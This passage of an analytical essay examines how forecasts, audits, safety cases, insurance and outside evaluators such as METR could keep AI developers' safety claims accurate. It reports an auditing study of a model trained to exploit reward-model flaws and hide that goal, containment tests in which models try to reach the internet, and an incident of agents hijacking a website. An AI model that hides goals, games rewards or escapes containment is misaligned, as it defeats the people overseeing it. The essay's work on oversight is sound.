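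Neither the sceptics nor the concerned group changed their estimates much. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The sceptics' arguments contributed little to that fall. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three attributed the change to growing attention to AI risk from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4. Each side could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap.

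The participants also looked for cruxes, questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers should change people's minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The Forecasting Research Institute calculated that learning the answer in 2030 should narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents by 5%, from 22.7 to about 21.5 percentage points. This figure doesn't measure the effect of the eight weeks of argument.

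A question can matter a great deal to someone and still do little to produce agreement. The institute gives the example of a concerned participant whose estimate starts at 25%. She sees a 20% chance of a reassuring answer, which would lower her estimate to 6.2%, and an 80% chance of a worrying one, which would raise it to 29.7% and take her further from the sceptics.

The result implies that better short-term forecasting won't settle the argument about catastrophe soon. One group could be right about most of what happens by 2030, and the other would still have reason to keep most of its view about 2100. Much of the dispute is about timing. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The groups nearly agreed on the probability of a broader set of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years, with the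 concerned group giving 40% and the sceptics 30%.

Waiting until 2100 might not settle the disagreement either. The sceptics gave a 99.88% probability that no catastrophe would happen by then, and the concerned group gave 80%. If none happens, someone who had thought the two views equally likely to be right should raise their probability that the sceptics are right from 50% to about 56%.

These estimates, like others of extinction risk, depend on more than how hard alignment is. The institute also chose people who strongly disagreed, so the gap is wider than it would be between two researchers picked at random. A collaboration on a narrower question, such as how often specialists will find misleading answers in a model's work next year, could bring people's views closer together, because they would soon see who was right.

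### Too few answers, or too much correction

Training and scoring work best when forecasters soon learn how accurate their forecasts were. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, argue that ordinary tournaments suit existential risk badly because feedback is slow and good short-term proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find. Their criticism carries extra weight because Tetlock did much to establish such tournaments.

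Few forecasts have been scored, even for the near term. The survey for 2025 that Epoch AI analysed had only three scorable questions about dangerous capabilities. The median forecasts on those three give a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 that answering 50% each time would give, though with so few questions that could easily be bad luck.

The past can also be a poor guide when conditions change quickly. Many participants in the same survey forecast the combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI by assuming that it would keep doubling or tripling each year, which is a sensible outside view, but it grew about 4.8-fold. In Steinhardt's contest, the forecast for mathematics was already too low, so lowering it to allow for the usual optimism about technology would have made it worse. If AI systems begin to speed up safety research as much as Leike hopes, forecasts based on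 earlier safety projects will be too pessimistic as well.

Correcting for optimism can therefore make forecasts too pessimistic. Park's British projects stayed within budget 62% of the time, against a target of 50%, so the budgets might have been slightly too generous. The difference might also be chance, since 39 projects with correct budgets would do at least that well about 10% of the time. Generous budgets can also increase spending, because builders tend to spend whatever money is available.

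Two people can also correct the same estimate for optimism without realizing it. Suppose an engineer first thinks her monitor has a 90% chance of working, remembers her earlier projects, and reports 60%, which is right. Her manager knows that engineers are optimistic and takes off another third, leaving 40%. The company may then cancel a monitor that was worth building. Engineers who expect the cut may instead raise their estimates to offset it.

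A developer needs to record both its engineers' original forecasts and the corrected ones to check whether its corrections are the right size. If, over 40 goals, the original forecasts average 30 points too high and the corrected ones 10 points too low, the developer should make its next corrections three-quarters as large.

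## Can outside scrutiny keep safety claims accurate?

Kahneman thought that even a dishonest forecast could be corrected if an independent body checked it. But in many industries, companies choose and pay their own auditors. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat measured how much this distorts audit reports, and what happens when someone else chooses and pays the auditors.

### The auditors of Gujarat

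Since 1996, factories in Gujarat with a high potential for pollution have had to hire an auditor, who visits three times a year to measure what they release into the air and water. Auditors needed technical qualifications, could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and could lose their licence for a false report. But factories could shop around for a lenient auditor. A proper audit of a textile factory, the most common type, cost about 40,000 rupees to carry out, but factories paid about 24,000 on average for an audit, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

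Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the state's pollution regulator. They randomly chose about half of 473 factories for the reform. Each of these factories got a randomly assigned auditor, paid a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the measurements. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how well their figures matched the repeat measurements. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

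Under the old arrangement, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they were less likely to attract attention than very low ones. The reform cut false reports by 80%, to about 6% of readings. The factories then reduced their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The dirtiest factories, which faced the harshest penalties, made the largest cuts.

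Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at the same time and reported more truthfully at the factories in the reform, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest auditors.

Duflo and colleagues made all their changes at once, so they can't say how much each one contributed. They think the changes depended on each other. A higher fee alone, for example, would not stop a factory from bribing its auditor. The reform was also expensive, with a fee almost twice the usual price, and roughly three in ten factories in each group still filed no audit.

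Auditors in Gujarat could compare each reading with a legal limit, and another team could repeat the measurement soon afterwards. Nobody can measure a model's alignment directly, so an honest AI auditor could still be wrong. The Gujarat experiment is strong evidence that auditors report more truthfully when the company they audit doesn't control their income, but it can't show how accurate AI audits would be.

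### Arguing that a system is safe

An AI auditor also has to judge what the test results mean. A safety case sets out the developer's reasoning so that others can examine it. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries used such arguments long before AI developers did.

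Suppose a company wants to release a model that knows a lot of chemistry. In its safety case, the company might claim that the model won't help a novice make a nerve agent. That claim could depend on a filter catching nearly all dangerous requests, on users being unable to remove the filter, and on the company's tests resembling real attacks. If the company has no evidence that its tests resembled real attacks, a reader can see the gap, which would be easy to miss in a system card with a hundred test scores. Small doubts also add up, so five independent claims that are each 95% likely have only a 77% chance of all being true.

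*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that developers should be able to explain why their systems are "safe enough", meaning that they don't pose an unacceptable risk. Someone has to decide which risks are acceptable, and if the developer does, it sets the standard its own system has to meet.

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who studies accidents, raised a more basic objection in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). She warned that safety cases invite confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. People who have to argue that a system is safe will focus on evidence that it is. She thought safety engineers should try to show that the system is unsafe.

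The standard example is the Nimrod, a British military surveillance aircraft. In September 2006 one caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people on board. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had recently finished a safety case that should have identified the danger. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, reported in 2009 that the safety case was full of errors. BAE had left over 40% of the hazards "open" and over 30% "unclassified". People involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years, much as people at NASA had been reassured by the shuttle's earlier flights.

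The Nimrod project had an independent adviser, the defence company QinetiQ, but Haddon-Cave found that QinetiQ had supported the approval of BAE's work without reading BAE's reports. An outside reviewer therefore provides little protection if nobody checks that the review took place.

One remedy is to have a separate team argue against the safety case. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) suggests that reviewers also read a "risk case", which argues that the system is too dangerous. This resembles the exercise of considering the opposite, except that nobody has to argue against their own work.

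Such a team may still go easy on its colleagues, especially if a harsh report would delay a release everybody wants. A company could reward the team for each serious fault that others confirm. Duflo and colleagues found some evidence, though not from random assignment, that the accuracy bonuses in Gujarat improved reporting more than the other changes did alone. Paying for every objection would be a mistake because the team would soon raise many trivial ones.

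### OpenAI's safety cases

On 28 September 2026, two months after the Hugging Face incident became public, OpenAI proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI says this documentation should ideally amount to a safety case, but it calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it will be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

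Some of the guidelines described in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* are specific enough for an outsider to check. Under the guidelines, developers should keep records of agents' activity that nobody can alter. They should also track how often models recognise that they are being tested, and set thresholds that block further progress. A monitor should be able to pause a training run automatically and alert a person. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so a developer could follow them and still produce a model that is unsafe to release.

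By November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved to each new stage, from research to use by staff to public release. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) also describes having teams of the company's strongest models try to reach the internet or contact agents they should be isolated from. This is close to what Leveson wanted, since the attackers succeed by showing that the containment fails. But these tests cover only one part of the safety argument, because a model that can't escape might still give dangerous advice after release.

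OpenAI names its own Safety Advisory Group and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board as reviewers, and says they "may" review and oversee its decisions. They could be strict, and according to the November post, OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1 Astra. But outsiders can't judge an argument they haven't read. OpenAI would make its claims much easier to check if it let an outside team read a full safety case and publish objections.

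### Searching a model for a hidden goal

Outside reviewers also need to be able to find a problem. Anthropic's 2025 auditing exercise, by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, is some of the best evidence on whether they can, because the organisers knew what the problem was.

Researchers trained a model to exploit flaws in a reward model, the system that scores a model's answers during training. They invented 52 such flaws, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, and trained the model on documents that described them. They then trained it to exploit some of the flaws, and it began to exploit others that it had only seen in the documents. Finally, they trained it not to reveal its goal when asked.

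The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data found the goal within the three days allowed, while the team with only a customer's access did not.

The result supports giving auditors much more access than customers have. However, only one team had limited access, and it might have failed for other reasons. Three successes are not many either, since all three teams with full access would succeed one time in eight even if each had only a 50% chance.

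The exercise was also easier than a real audit. The teams knew there was something to find, and the training data contained documents about the invented flaws, whereas a goal that a model developed by accident might have no such documents behind it. The organisers also didn't include an ordinary model for comparison, so the exercise can't show how often auditors would report a flaw in a harmless model.

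Organisers could use planted faults to test real auditors. Suppose they gave an auditor 20 models, having secretly planted a fault in ten of them. If the auditor found seven of the ten faults and reported a fault in two of the other models, readers would have some idea how far to trust its next report. Like the repeat measurements in Gujarat, this would provide a check on auditors' accuracy, but a more limited one, because it would measure only how well they find faults that people know how to plant.

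### Evaluators inside Anthropic

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that six METR employees were working inside the company as independent evaluators. They have company laptops, office space and about the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or, in general, model architecture. Amodei had proposed this in September, and OpenAI has promised to do the same.

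Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can require METR to remove information in narrow categories agreed in advance, but METR can say publicly whether it thinks the removal was justified. *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), from the Argentine news site Infobae, adds that METR had already reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports over the previous year.

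These terms are better than they might have been. Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, but a source said Anthropic had since become more open, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. The day before the announcement, METR called for private interviews with staff, timely publication, and disclosure of limits on access.

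Other evaluators have fewer rights than METR, which is in the highest of three tiers that Anthropic is setting up. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is in the lowest. It does narrow investigations and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval. SecureBio has published a trial review of one risk report and was reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the next.

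Anthropic bars its evaluators from owning shares in the company or depending on it for money, according to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, from the French technology site Clubic. METR is funded mainly by donations, which removes the worst problem with Gujarat's old system, but Anthropic still chose its evaluator.

| | Gujarat before the reform | Gujarat after the reform | METR at Anthropic |
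|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The factory | Researchers, at random | Anthropic |
| Who pays | The factory | A central fund | Mainly METR's donors |
| What the auditor compares results with | Legal pollution limits | Legal pollution limits | No agreed standard for alignment |
| Who receives the findings | The factory and the regulator | The factory and the regulator | The public, with some information removed |

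An evaluator that doesn't need a company's money may still need the company to grant it access. METR's influence depends partly on access that few other organisations have, so it has a reason to avoid disputes that could end that access. Suppose 20% of models have a serious fault. If an independent auditor reports 80% of such faults and never raises a false alarm, a clean report cuts the chance of a fault from 20% to about 5%. If an auditor who fears losing access reports only 20% of them, a clean report cuts the chance only to about 17%. Nobody has shown that METR withholds findings, and its freedom to publish makes that less likely. A rule that let someone other than the company choose the evaluator, or made it hard for the company to remove one, would reduce the pressure further.

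Anthropic compares the scheme to bank supervision, in which regulators place examiners inside the largest banks. Those examiners have legal powers, while METR is there by agreement. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs welcomed the scheme in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, but argued that six people can't audit a frontier AI company. They would spend most of their time keeping up with internal reports, and the public might wrongly treat anything they hadn't examined as safe. METR could reduce that risk by publishing a list of what it did and didn't examine.

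More access also has drawbacks. Evaluators may work with several companies, so each company worries that its secrets will reach a rival. METR therefore keeps the team's work at Anthropic separate even from METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects. This protects confidential information but leaves fewer people who can catch the team's mistakes.

### Audit laws and the White House accord

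The companies have not always volunteered bad news. In September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German website that spring and that company officials had known for weeks without disclosing it. California's governor signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on the same day that OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules, including independent assessments. The laws create a framework for outside evaluations and audits of AI systems, according to the Reuters report, which The Business Times carried under the title *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*.

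Illinois will start requiring audits of developers in 2028. A legal duty makes it harder for a company to end an audit because it dislikes the findings. But Gujarat also required audits by law, with severe penalties on paper, and they were still unreliable. How well the Illinois audits work will depend heavily on who selects and pays the auditors, whether they can see training records, and whether anyone checks their work.

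The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is weaker because it is voluntary. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* describes it as an agreement to conduct independent evaluations, and the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* says it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Because no law backs the accord, the auditor can see only what the company agrees to show and publish only what its contract allows. If the company also hires and pays the auditor, the arrangement will resemble the one that failed in Gujarat.

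The accord could still be useful. If all six companies published their auditors' terms, customers and journalists could see which company allowed the least access. Each company would also find it easier to accept an audit that its rivals had to accept.

### What would an insurer charge?

Insurers lose money if they underestimate a risk, so they have a reason to estimate it accurately. Suppose a developer wants a policy that pays $10 billion if its model causes a certain kind of disaster within a year. An insurer asks for $300 million, of which $100 million covers its costs and profit. The remaining $200 million implies a 2% chance of a claim. If the developer has told the public the chance is 0.1%, it will have to explain why it can't persuade the insurer.

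Insurers can also make accidents less likely. Trout lists several ways, such as charging careless customers more, monitoring them, and refusing to cover those who ignore safety rules. But insurance creates moral hazard: people take less care when someone else will pay for the damage. Insurance improves safety only if the insurer's efforts outweigh that effect.

Trout describes some insurers that enforced safety codes and paid for safety research, and others that encouraged box-ticking or underpriced their policies to win customers. Competition could also make insurers' risk estimates less informative. If five insurers price the same risk, the developer will tend to buy from the one with the lowest estimate, so the winner's curse applies to insurers too.

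Trout proposes a single specialised insurer, preferably owned by the developers it covers, for catastrophic risks that ordinary policies exclude. He thinks governments would have to require the insurance, because such an insurer is unlikely to appear otherwise. He would also bar each developer from insuring itself through its own company. With only one insurer, developers couldn't shop around for the most optimistic risk estimate. Joint ownership would give each developer a reason to care about the others' accidents, but it would make the estimate less independent of the industry.

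The premium for even a well-designed policy would reflect a narrower risk than the one that worries Hubinger. A liability insurer estimates the chance that it will have to pay, which depends on the courts as well as on the model. It also caps its payout, so the premium can't reflect the full cost of a disaster far beyond that cap, and nobody could collect on a policy against human extinction. Insurance prices would be most useful for serious accidents that leave courts and companies intact, especially if insurers had records of smaller incidents to learn from.

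### Rules for the research behind the claims

Auditors and insurers rely on published research, which is rarely verified independently. In July 2026 Navaie proposed a code of eight principles for AI safety and alignment research, including independent verification of important claims. Journals, funders and companies could use the code's three-level scoring system. The code also has four levels of disclosure, because publishing some evidence in full could help attackers or reveal trade secrets.

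Navaie's code is meant to leave a record that others can inspect and dispute, and he does not claim that following it would make a system safe. In his small pilot, nine of ten papers discussed their limitations, but only four reported worst-case results or results under attack. In a separate trial of the scoring system on eight papers, the papers hardly ever stated the remaining risk as a number.

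The scorers in that trial agreed well, with a kappa of 0.79 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect). This suggests that people can apply the rules consistently, but it doesn't show that papers with higher scores are more often right. To test that, researchers could score a set of papers and then try to replicate their main findings.

Rules can also encourage shallow compliance. A company might add a table of uncertainties to every paper without changing any decision, just as people on the Nimrod project filled in forms about hazards they didn't resolve. Navaie's code includes seven measures against gaming, but most of the code is still untested. He also expects a problem with adoption, because if only one company follows the code, it may look less safe than rivals that report only their successes. Journals and funders could reduce this disadvantage by applying the same rules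 to everyone.

### What can auditors check now?

All of these arrangements still need a standard. Bowkis and colleagues describe the final product of alignment research as an estimate of the probability that the next model is not scheming. The estimate has to be both reassuring and well calibrated, but researchers can't check its calibration by releasing a hundred possibly dangerous models and counting how many cause disasters. An outside team that shares the developer's assumptions might approve the same mistake.

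OpenAI's later proposal for rules shared between companies has a similar gap. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary on ai-today.org, developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before exceeding agreed limits on capability. The first check would be on how well people can monitor a model. The proposal doesn't specify those limits or how to pass the check. Companies may therefore agree to it easily, and then disagree when one of them fails the check.

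Before anyone settles these questions, auditors can check whether a company ran the tests it reported, left out unfavourable results, recorded every serious incident, or released a model after it failed a test. Such an audit would establish whether the company's account of its own evidence was complete, which employees who speak to reporters can seldom prove. Auditors could do this without having to establish that the model was aligned.

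Auditors can also check companies' forecasts. In January, a company could tell METR that its agents will break a rule in fewer than 2% of tasks in June. METR and the company would agree in advance on what counts as breaking a rule, and METR would choose the June tasks at random from the company's records so the company couldn't pick easy ones. If METR found a rate of 6%, it would publish both numbers. After a few years of such forecasts, outsiders could judge how far to trust the company's next one.
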